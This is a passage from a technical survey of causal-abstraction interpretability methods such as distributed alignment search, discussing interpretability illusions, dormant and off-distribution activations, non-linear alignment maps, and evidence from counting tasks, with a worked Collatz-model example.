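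To test whether the subspaces were distinct, Trinley and colleagues froze each rotation and applied it to data designed for the other mechanisms. The most-recent-pronoun subspace behaved differently from the other two, but the given-pronoun and stereotype subspaces largely overlapped. A weighted mixture of all three mechanisms explained 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, but the researchers fitted it using swaps of full activations, without the learned rotations, so this result doesn't confirm that the three subspaces are separate.

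For the base-27 Collatz model, a breakdown by class would be more useful than an overall score. If the subspace holds k′, swaps should produce the predicted answer in all 14 combinations of base class and source class. If it holds the class label or the total k + k′, swaps should succeed only in the four combinations where base and source share k. If the model uses a stored k′ only when k = 1, swaps should succeed only in the ten combinations whose base has k = 1.

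## When a successful swap misleads

Suppose DAS finds a subspace in the base-27 Collatz model, and swapping it between inputs turns 7 into 14 and 28 as the graph predicts, even on held-out pairs. The model still may not store k′ there, because the swap could have worked by pushing the network into a state that no input produces, or by changing a different quantity that has the same effect on the tested inputs.

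### A direction that ordinary inputs never use

In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates, x and y. On ordinary inputs, x is 1 or −1 depending on the variable of interest, and y is always 0. Later layers read y but ignore x. Swapping x alone therefore doesn't affect the output, and neither does swapping y alone, since that replaces 0 with 0.

The base is now (−1, 0), the source is (1, 0), and the swap is along the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2. The source minus the base is (2, 0), whose dot product with u is √2. Adding √2u = (1, 1) to the base gives (0, 1). The swap has turned a difference in x into a nonzero y, which later layers respond to. If the base and source are exchanged, the result is (0, −1), so the sign of y follows the sign of the source's x, as the sign of a stored variable would.

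Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call x causally disconnected, y dormant, and the apparent success an interpretability illusion. To demonstrate it, they built a small network that turns a number t into the hidden activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (t, 0, t) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals t. Only h₃ carries the number to the output. Yet with a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives the activation (3, 2, 1) and the output 2·2 + 1 = 5. The swap works for every pair of numbers, so testing on held-out values would not expose the problem.

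A larger swap that copies both h₁ and h₂ from the source shows that the diagonal swap's success is misleading, because it gives (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. The diagonal swap succeeds only because it changes h₁ and h₂ together in a way that no input does.

### Name order in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the book to", which the model should complete with "Anna". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads and contributes almost nothing to the task.

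The researchers used DAS to learn one direction for name order in the residual stream after layer 8, and another in the 3,072 hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects and templates.

They then split each direction v into a part that the next weight matrix maps to zero and a remainder. An MLP block multiplies its hidden activations by an output matrix W before adding the result to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, W reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so it sends at least 2,304 dimensions to zero. The null part, v_null, is the projection of v onto those dimensions, so W·v_null = 0. The remainder, v_read = v − v_null, is the only part that can affect the output. If the activations vary along v_read as they would for a stored variable, swapping along v_read alone should work about as well as swapping along v. If v_read is dormant, swapping along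 it alone should lose most of the effect.

Every direction in the residual stream affects at least one later layer, so the researchers counted a direction there as read if the three main name-copying heads use it to compute where to attend.

The table gives the fall in the log odds of the correct name over the wrong one, as a percentage of their original value. A figure above 100% means the log odds favor the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the swap. Parentheses show the share of answers that flipped.

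| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Read part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Null part only | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

In the MLP block, the null part cannot have any effect by itself, but removing it cuts the swap's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Swapping the whole block slightly raises the model's confidence in the correct name. In the residual stream, the read part keeps nearly all of the effect. The residual-stream direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

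Enlarging the subspace to 100 dimensions in the MLP block made the illusion slightly stronger. DAS found a direction with an even bigger effect when the block's weights were replaced with random ones, so the illusion seems to depend on where the block is rather than what it has learned. The hidden layer is wide enough that anything readable in the residual stream usually remains readable there, which supplies the null part of the direction. The output matrix can write in almost any direction of the residual stream, which supplies the dormant part.

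The same could happen in the Collatz encoder. If the encoder writes k′ into the residual stream in layer 2 and uses it in layer 4, the MLP block in layer 3 probably contains a direction that, when swapped, changes the number of halvings, even if that block does nothing with k′.

Makelov and colleagues also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL with 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP block to change one answer into the other. Swapping activations along this direction had a strong effect, but swapping only its read part or the whole block did not. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the difference between the two facts' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the direction's null part and 0.4 with its read part.

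Dormant pathways may explain why researchers can rewrite a fact by changing an MLP block's weights even in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that each of their swaps corresponds to such a weight change, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information. (Geiger, the lead author of the DAS paper, is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original.)

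They base their main argument on the small network again, where h₃ plainly carries the number. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, they calculate that swapping the read part alone raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change, so the test would reject the right direction.

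However, this result depends on leaving the read part at its original length of about 0.45. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length 1, which here is (0, 2, 1)/√5. Swapping along that vector copies the source's value of 2h₂ + h₃, which is the output itself, so the result is 5. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but here it removes the loss.

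Rescaling doesn't make the test useful in this network. Because the network outputs a single number, every direction that affects the output has the same read part after rescaling and passes the test, including the illusory one. GPT-2's MLP block has 768 outputs, so different directions can have different read parts, and according to Wu and colleagues the original code rescaled them. The counterexample therefore doesn't undermine the GPT-2 result.

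Wu and colleagues are right that a direction the model uses can have a large null part, because inputs make activations vary in many directions and nothing forces that variation to avoid the directions that later weights ignore. The rescaled test allows for this in the simplest case, where two activations differ only along v. Swapping the rescaled read part then changes the block's output exactly as much as swapping v does. The result is harder to interpret when the activations also differ in other ways that overlap with the read part.

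They also criticize the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of them right, so they read the result as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage fall in log odds can exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the log odds fall by about 50% but the behaviour is the same. But GPT-2's original preference was much stronger, at about 33 to 1. A 47% fall in log odds would leave it at about 6 or 7 to 1, which is a considerable change for one direction in one block. Still, researchers who judged the direction by IIA alone would not have been misled.

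The factual-recall experiment is weaker because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer for that pair. Wu and colleagues would not expect such a direction to work on other facts, and they compare it to a trivial causal graph that stores only the answer. The conference version partly concedes this by suggesting that the illusion is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. But overfitting can't fully explain the name-order result, which held for new names and templates.

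When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order experiment, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, much like the original. So both groups place the name order in the residual stream, but they disagree about how to describe the direction in the MLP block. It could belong to a pair of subspaces that both carry the name order and normally cancel out, in which case the swap reveals real structure. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible. They also accept that rotating their small network's hidden layer exchanges the roles of the "right" and "illusory" directions. But they think cancellation is unlikely in GPT-2 because the effect appears even with random weights. Their view also relies on treating attention heads and MLP blocks as separate units with separate jobs.

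### How often DAS takes a hidden route

The exchange also left open how common such cases are among subspaces with a high IIA. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but became active when an edit pushed later layers outside their usual range. Switching the pathways off showed which swaps depended on them.

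One task was to continue a sentence with "he" or "she". The researchers trained DAS on models with planted pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range, and 81% to 100% of its successful swaps got most of their effect from those pathways. The swaps were in the residual stream, so following Makelov and colleagues' recommendation to search there instead of inside an MLP block reduces the risk of a misleading swap but does not remove it.

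Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in models they had not modified. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful swaps relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, where the share was about 30%. This occurred only at the last token and when they excluded from the DAS search the subspace that seemed to carry the real signal. These rates may be too low because their method can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

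The way DAS is trained can also exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if an activation is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole, ignoring terms quadratic or higher in the size of the change. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if swapping the rest has the opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP block, swapping the learned direction had an effect of 46.7% and swapping the whole block had an effect of −8%, so the rest would contribute about −55%.

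The usual cross-entropy loss favours directions with exaggerated effects because it keeps rewarding a higher probability for the target answer. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz swapped a DAS direction between film reviews in the model's final activation. The swap changed the log odds three times as much as replacing the entire review did. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input instead, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that a direction carries the variable.

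Their comparison applies when the desired answer is the source's own answer, which is not the case for Collatz swaps that change only k′.

### When edited activations leave their natural range

Swaps made without DAS can also produce unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* illustrates this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. The paper proves that for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, some pair of points can be combined this way to give a point outside the shape. It also measured a shift away from natural activations for three common methods, including Boundless DAS on the price-tagging task.

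Many of these shifts are harmless. If later layers depend only on a coordinate's sign, an unusually large positive value has the same effect as a typical one. Other shifts produce the expected answer by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive.

In one example from the paper, an activation (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) feeds three units, and the network answers A if any unit is active. Two natural activations belong to class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two to class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The last unit is active only if h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive, so none of these four activates it. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the class A mean minus the class B mean, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The activation (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers A as intended. But only the last unit is active, with a value of 0.5, so the result is no evidence of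 how the network normally recognizes A.

An unnatural activation can also leave the answer unchanged in one context and alter it in another. The paper therefore recommends repeating swaps in several contexts. It also stresses that whether a shift away from natural activations is harmful depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

The proposed remedy changes how DAS is trained. For each swap, the researcher averages natural activations that already have the intended combination of values. In the Collatz model, a swap that changes k′ from 2 to 1 in the base 19 should give an activation with k = 2 and k′ = 1, so the target h* is the mean over ordinary inputs in that class. Training then adds a penalty to the DAS loss,

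ε · (½‖h′ − h*‖² − ½ cos(h′, h*)),

where h′ is the edited activation, cos is the cosine similarity, and ε sets the weight of the penalty. Lowering k′ in an input that the base-27 model handles always leads to another class it handles, so a target is available for every swap.

On the price-tagging task, small values of ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. Another version applied the penalty only within the variables' subspaces and omitted the usual DAS loss. In a small artificial network with ten classes, it reduced the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes outside the training set.

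The evidence for better generalization comes only from artificial data, and the penalty discourages harmless shifts along with harmful ones. A swap that stays closer to natural activations may also still use hidden pathways. Liu and Chen instead penalized unusual activity in the layers after the edit. Without this new penalty, nearly all DAS successes in GPT-2 worked mainly through planted pathways. With it, under 5% did. The penalty did not help when they barred DAS from the subspace that carried the real signal.

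### An "arithmetic truth" subspace that held the model's answer

A swap can also act through the model's normal pathway and still mislead researchers about which variable the subspace holds. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, presented at ICML 2026, applied DAS to three language models judging whether arithmetic was correct. It found a subspace that could steer wrong judgements towards the right ones, so the subspace seemed to represent arithmetic truth.

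However, a probe trained to decode the truth did no better than chance on held-out samples, while a probe trained to decode the model's own prediction was perfect. The paper concludes that the subspace held a bias towards one prediction. The probe results also imply that the models' predictions on those samples were little better than chance, because otherwise a truth probe could have beaten chance by decoding those predictions.

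Suppose a model is about to accept a false equation. Copying in the subspace's activations from a false equation that the model correctly rejects should make it reject the first equation too, whether the subspace encodes whether the equation is true or the model's verdict. A false equation that the model wrongly accepts is a more informative source. Copying its activations into a run on a false equation that the model rejects should change nothing if the subspace encodes truth, but should make the model accept the equation if the subspace encodes the verdict.

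When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their judgements improved, and the paper finds that the models achieved this by bypassing the subspace. So the subspace could control the answer even if the models checked the arithmetic elsewhere.

### Checks on a successful swap

The most direct check is to measure how far the edited activations lie from natural ones. *reward-lens*, software for studying models that score other models' answers, uses the Mahalanobis distance,

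D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)),

where a is the edited activation and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of natural ones. By default, *reward-lens* (2026) flags activations with D above 2, and treats a flagged edit as harmful if it has at least a tenth of the original effect. Neither rule would suit the Collatz model. In 512 dimensions, D is typically about √512 ≈ 23 even for natural activations that follow a normal distribution, so the threshold should come from held-out natural activations. And every successful swap has a large effect, so the size of the effect can't separate good swaps from bad ones.

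A control position can make the distance more informative. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that edits at two neighbouring token positions moved activations about equally far from their usual state, but only edits at one position changed the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the change. The paper also reports a cosine similarity above 0.99 between edited and original activations. This is weak evidence that the edits were small, because 95% of pairs of ordinary activations had a similarity of at least 0.997.

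Even a well-calibrated distance can fail to detect a misleading swap. On Liu and Chen's "he" or "she" task, swaps that worked through planted pathways were often closer to natural activations than genuine swaps were, so using distance to the nearest natural activation to identify the misleading swaps was less accurate than guessing. Their own test limits each neuron in later layers to the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the swap's effect disappears. This worked well when individual neurons left their range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual.

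A successful Collatz swap gives an even number, so neuron activity after the swap should stay within the range seen in natural runs that also give even numbers, such as the base-27 model's power-of-two errors.

The null-part test applies directly to any subspace inside an MLP block, as long as the experimenter rescales the read part. The residual stream may have no exact null part, so there the experimenter can enlarge the subspace instead. Adding directions that also vary with k′ shouldn't destroy the effect, provided they don't carry k or other information about n. If the effect disappears, the original swap may have depended on a mismatch between the edited and unedited parts.

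That mismatch is possible only if the two parts normally vary together. In the two-coordinate example, the coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 always equals the one along (1, −1)/√2. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) therefore looks for subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, and argues that swapping them is less likely to create unnatural activations. A model may also store a variable twice, so strong dependence doesn't prove that there is an illusion.

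Testing on held-out values would expose a direction that fits only one pair of facts, but not the illusion in Makelov and colleagues' small network, where the wrong direction works for every number. For the Collatz model, this test means leaving out a whole value of k′ when fitting the subspace.

Finally, the experimenter should fit probes for rival variables to the coordinates inside the subspace. For k′, the rivals include k, the total k + k′, the last binary digits of n and the parity of the model's answer. The inputs should separate these variables as far as possible. Inputs like 213, where the model stops halving too early, also separate the correct k′ from the value the model uses. If a rival is easier to decode than k′, the experimenter should next run a swap for which the two variables predict different outputs.

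## How flexible the map from activations to variables may be

Every swap so far has copied coordinates within a flat subspace. This restriction comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store some concepts (the weak version) or all concepts (the strong version) along directions in activation space.

Causal abstraction requires only an alignment map, an invertible function that turns activations into coordinates for the algorithm's variables, so it requires neither version. DAS uses a rotation for this map, but an invertible nonlinear map would also fit the definition.

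### Curved codes and inseparable codes

A linear swap can work even when a variable's values lie on a curve. Suppose the points for k′ = 1, 2 and 3 lie on a circle in some plane. If the subspace includes the whole plane, the swap copies both coordinates from the source and moves the base exactly to the source's point. Copying only one coordinate could produce a point off the circle.

Linear swaps fail when two variables share a subspace and no rotation separates them. Suppose a plane encodes k′ as the distance from the origin and k as the angle, with k = 1 pointing right and k = 2 pointing up. The input 37 has k = 1 and k′ = 3, so its activation is (3, 0). The input 19 has k = 2 and k′ = 2, so its activation is (0, 2). Swapping only k′ from 19 into 37 should give (2, 0).

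Copying both coordinates from the source (0, 2) into the base (3, 0) gives (0, 2), which changes k as well. Copying only the first gives (0, 0), and copying only the second gives (3, 2). No other subspace gives the desired result, (2, 0), because the lines from a swapped activation to its base and its source always meet at a right angle, and at (2, 0) they don't. An alignment map that converts the plane to distance and angle solves the problem, because the swap can then replace the distance 3 with 2 and keep the angle.

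### Storing position by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code of this inseparable kind in recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and carries a single activation from step to step. These networks had to read and then repeat up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, so the activation after the last token had to hold the whole sequence. Even the two narrowest networks, with 48 and 64 dimensions, repeated 95% and 97% of sequences perfectly.

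The researchers first used a variant of DAS to look for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence, then for each pair of neighbouring tokens. Both searches failed on the narrow networks. The table shows how often the edited network produced exactly the predicted sequence, averaged over five training runs.

| Width | Subspace per token | Subspace per pair of tokens | Edit by magnitude |
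|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The last column shows a test of a different idea, that the narrow networks store each token at a scale set by its position. This was suggested by the gates that admit new input, which closed gradually as the sequence went on. Similarly, in decimal notation, the number 352 encodes three digits as one point on a line. Adding 20 changes the middle digit from 5 to 7, but no direction holds the middle digit alone. To replace a token, Csordás and colleagues added the difference between learned vectors for the new and old tokens, multiplied by a learned scale for that position.

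A weakness in DAS probably doesn't explain the zeros, because DAS succeeded on an equally narrow control network that did not read its own outputs back in. Having too few dimensions seems to matter more, since the wide networks gave each position its own subspace. The Collatz encoder is 512 dimensions wide and the base-27 model handles only three values of k′, so a linear code is a reasonable first guess. But if linear swaps failed there, k′ could still be present in another form.

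Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody had yet found a non-linear code for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A more recent result, in Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), comes close. Hewitt tested two assumptions that often accompany the linear representation hypothesis, that a larger step along a direction means more of the same concept and that the sum of two directions represents both concepts.

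Hewitt trained a single vector that steered language models for four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steered for different tasks and whose sum steered for an unrelated third task. Both assumptions therefore fail for these vectors.

This is strong evidence that later layers can respond to a direction in a highly non-linear way, but weaker evidence about how the models store sentiment on ordinary inputs, because gradient descent searched for vectors with these odd properties. Hewitt expects the objection that such vectors are unnatural. He replies that differences between mean activations are odd objects too, so critics should define "natural" precisely. For swaps, we can partly define it, because the swapped coordinates come from the model's own run on a real input. The result therefore counts more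 against steering k′ by increasing the steering strength than against swapping it.

Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors for 950 concepts with the features of a sparse autoencoder in Gemma-2-2B-IT. The feature for the intended concept was among a vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time. Either a vector can steer towards a concept without resembling the model's representation of it, or the autoencoder's features are a poor standard for judging that representation.

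### Any network, any algorithm

If linear maps can miss a variable, a more flexible map seems like the obvious remedy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on flexibility, the remedy makes the test meaningless. For any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions, some alignment map makes every swap come out as the algorithm predicts:

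1. The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as texts and whole numbers do.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the rest of the network give it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each variable and leave at least one spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

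These conditions are mild. The researchers prove that a transformer with random initial weights meets the second with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in language models with very large vocabularies, but rarely seems to in practice.

The proof constructs the map by first giving each input's activation a unique code in every coordinate, which is possible because there are enough real numbers for every input. When the Collatz model processes 37, every coordinate, including the one assigned to k′, therefore identifies the input as 37. The coordinate assigned to k′ determines k′ only because it determines everything about the input.

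Now the experimenter copies the k′ coordinate from a run on 13. One coordinate identifies 13 and the rest identify 37, a mixture that no ordinary input produces. The first step did not specify which activation this mixture stands for, so the proof can assign it one from which the network outputs 14, as the graph predicts. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Small changes to it leave the output the same, so there are enough such activations to give every mixture its own, which keeps the map invertible.

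The map has in effect become a lookup table of correct answers. It could just as well contain the answers for k + k′ or for any other variable whose predicted outputs the model can produce. Network A, which stores k′, and network B, which runs a separate function for each class, would both score 100%.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, unrestricted maps find every variable in every network, and there is no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be between these extremes.

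### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network, which is non-linear but easy to invert. They started with the equality task from the original DAS paper.

On trained networks, rotations scored well in the first layer and much worse in the third, as in the original study. The reversible map scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference between layers under rotations may not show where the network keeps its variables. Even on untrained networks, the most complex reversible map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer. Simpler maps, including rotations, reached similar scores only as training progressed.

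The second task was to complete a sentence about two people by supplying the right name, as in Makelov and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2. The graph stores whether the giver is the first or second person named. In untrained Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, reversible maps reached 100%.

Rotations scored close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. An eight-layer reversible map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, even though the largest model started to learn the task only around training step 3,000. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task themselves.

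The untrained networks don't solve their tasks, so the theorem does not cover them. The results for these networks are in one respect more troubling than the theorem, because an ordinary training procedure found maps that supplied the ability they lacked.

A third experiment is the most informative because the researchers knew which algorithm each network was trained to use. The task is to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r each record whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm stores two variables, "p and q" and "q and r". The other stores "q" and "p or r", which give the same output. The researchers trained one network for each algorithm, with its two variables in the second layer, and then tested both networks for both algorithms.

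With rotations, the correct algorithm scored about 100% in that layer. The wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second, where an edit with no effect would score 50%. With more flexible reversible maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first network and both scored 100% in the second. Here the scores clearly favored the correct algorithm only when the map was restricted to be linear.

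### Do generalization and simplicity answer the theorem?

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and place it in an older debate about what it takes for a physical system to run a program. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost anything runs almost any program if we can match physical states to program states however we like. A common response was to require that the causes and effects match as well. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough when the map is unrestricted.

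They reply that implementing an algorithm is different from being well explained by it. They accept that a network implements every algorithm the theorem assigns to it, since the map gives perfect control over the network's output. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, on variants of the task and after further training. An algorithm that fits only through a contrived map is unlikely to do so.

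One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. Their main test used new sentences but kept the names used in fitting. When they tested with new names, they found no working map for the untrained language model, so its earlier map had apparently depended on particular names. For the trained model, the reversible map still scored perfectly and the rotation scored fairly high.

However, the experiment with two known algorithms shows that testing generalization isn't enough. The reversible map fitted the wrong algorithm even on fresh random vectors, so it cannot have memorized its test cases. Presumably it learned a general rule for computing the wrong algorithm's variables from the right ones, which can't be ruled out by the new inputs that would reveal memorization.

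Reversible networks learned maps for two of the three algorithms in the equality task, although Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even these networks could not learn the contrived maps, and are also somewhat reassured by that difficulty. The networks failed only on the algorithm that stores the first object itself, which scored around 50% with every kind of map. The map was probably too small, since the same design scored over 99% on its own training data when it had 1,000 examples to fit, but no more than 55% with 1.28 million.

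Another reply is to prefer the algorithm that needs the simplest map. Training seems to make simple maps sufficient. In the largest Pythia model, reversible maps with one or two layers eventually reached 100% accuracy, although early in training only deeper ones did. But there is no agreed way to weigh a map's accuracy against its simplicity. Research on probes faced the same problem and, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never resolved it. They recommend choosing the map case by case, using linear maps where there is reason to expect a linear code.

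A simple map need not be linear. The magnitude edit for recurrent networks is non-linear, but it consists only of a vector for each token and a rule that sets the scale for each position, so it cannot store a table of answers. The researchers chose its form after looking at how the gates behaved. If linear swaps failed on the Collatz model, a map of this kind, such as one that separates distance from angle, would be much safer to try than a general reversible network.

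The theorem does not make every non-linear result worthless. A flexible map for k′ would be some evidence that the model encodes k′ if the same kind of map failed both on an untrained copy of the model and for rival variables such as k + k′. The map should also work for combinations of k and k′ that were not used to fit it. Without these tests, an IIA of 100% could come entirely from the map.

### Linear maps can also connect unrelated directions

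Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the danger without removing it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear map that joins two unrelated directions. One direction separates inputs by some property, and the other steers the output. The paper's motivating example is a false rule of English in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

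Suppose one coordinate of an activation is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and another is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Later layers use only the second to choose between "is" and "are". The base input is "The man next to the counter", with activation (−3, −1), and the source input is "The woman next to the counter", with activation (3, −1). Replacing the base's component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 with the source's adds (3, 3) and gives (0, 2), so the model continues with "are". This swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender that way.

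Unlike a dormant direction, the number coordinate varies on ordinary inputs and the model relies on it. In this small example, swapping only the second coordinate would expose the problem, because both sentences are singular and nothing would change. A real model also uses gender to choose between "he" and "she", so the experimenter may find no unused part to remove.

The researchers report that DAS found such features in grammatical agreement and in two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. The same could happen in the Collatz model. If k′ can be read from one direction and another direction happens to double the output, a linear map might combine the two into something that looks like a loop counter.

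### When several descriptions fit

Even a map that picks out something the network uses may not be the only correct one. In the recurrent networks with 1,024 dimensions, swapping linear subspaces worked every time, and editing the same activations by magnitude worked 94% of the time. Sutter and colleagues note that Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit several subspaces of it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that more than one alignment map may connect an algorithm to a network even when both are fixed.

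For example, suppose the Collatz model stores k in one coordinate and k′ in another, and later layers read both. An invertible linear map converts (k, k′) to (k, k + k′). With 37 as the base and 11 as the source, swapping k′ gives 28, while swapping k + k′ and keeping k gives 14. Both outputs match the predictions of their corresponding graphs, so the network satisfies both graphs.

DAS would allow only the first description here, because a rotation keeps the coordinates perpendicular and the second description needs coordinates that aren't. But networks need not store their variables in perpendicular directions, so the choice between the two descriptions depends partly on a convention of the method.

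In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) call the group of coordinates assigned to one variable a block, and consider edits that set whole blocks. They prove that a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on a given set of blocks if and only if it consists of invertible changes inside each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates.

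Changing from k′ to k + k′ mixes two blocks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it preserves abstractions. In the new coordinates, "set k′ to 2" becomes "set the total to k + 2", which isn't a fixed value because it depends on the current k. Because the theorem covers all abstractions at once, a change that mixes blocks must break at least one abstraction but may preserve a particular one.

In a small experiment on synthetic data, Zaghw and colleagues trained autoencoders independently and transferred block edits from one to another. The edits still had roughly their intended effects. This result supports comparing whole subspaces rather than individual axes when researchers train a model twice or repeat a DAS search from different starting points.

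However, the theorem assumes the correct blocks are known, and DAS is not guaranteed to find them. If one search returns a subspace for k′ and another, using slanted coordinates, returns one for k + k′, each may pass every swap required by its own graph.

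## Evidence on counts, remaining length and program variables

Several groups have run some of these tests on quantities that resemble a loop length. In the most similar task, a network must count tokens and later use the count to decide when to stop.

### One count in recurrent networks

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to match a quantity. The network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens and then a trigger token. It must then produce one response token for each object token, followed by an end token. The network has to track the quantity even though no token names a number.

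At least two programs solve this task. One keeps a single count, adding one for each object and subtracting one for each response, and stops when the count reaches zero. The other counts objects and responses separately and stops when the totals match. Both also store the phase, meaning whether the trigger has appeared yet.

Grant and colleagues compared these programs in GRUs and LSTMs, two kinds of recurrent network. They used DAS to look for a subspace for each variable, usually trying two sizes, 16 dimensions and half of the activation's dimensions, and keeping the better result. For example, if the base run has seen three objects, the trigger and one response, its count is 2. If the source run has just read its fifth object, its count is 5. Replacing only the base's count with the source's should make the base give five more responses and then stop. Neither run would do this unedited,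 because the base would normally give two more responses and the source has not yet reached its trigger. A swap passed only if every later token that the program determines was correct.

When objects and responses had different tokens, the single-count program fitted best, which suggests that the networks use one subspace to count both up and down. The subspace appeared early, since IIA and task accuracy rose together during training. Wider networks also had higher IIA. Grant and colleagues suspect that extra width makes two variables more likely to end up in perpendicular subspaces.

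Picking out neurons by eye worked poorly. In an LSTM with 20 dimensions, two neurons visibly tracked the count, but swapping both gave an IIA of 39.9%. In another network of the same size, a single direction found using an invertible linear map gave an IIA of 82.6% for the count.

The networks do not encode the count as a perfectly discrete variable. IIA fell smoothly as the counts grew and as the gap between the base and source counts widened. Small counts were more common both in the networks' training data and in the data used to fit DAS, so it is hard to tell how much of this decline comes from how the networks encode counts.

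The result became much less clear after a small change to the task, in which objects and responses shared the same token. Rotations no longer recovered either program in the GRUs, and invertible linear maps scored above 95% for both the single count and the two separate counts. The single count is the number of objects minus the number of responses, so non-orthogonal coordinates can turn one description into the other, as with k′ and k + k′. Grant and colleagues therefore don't conclude that these networks store a distinct count.

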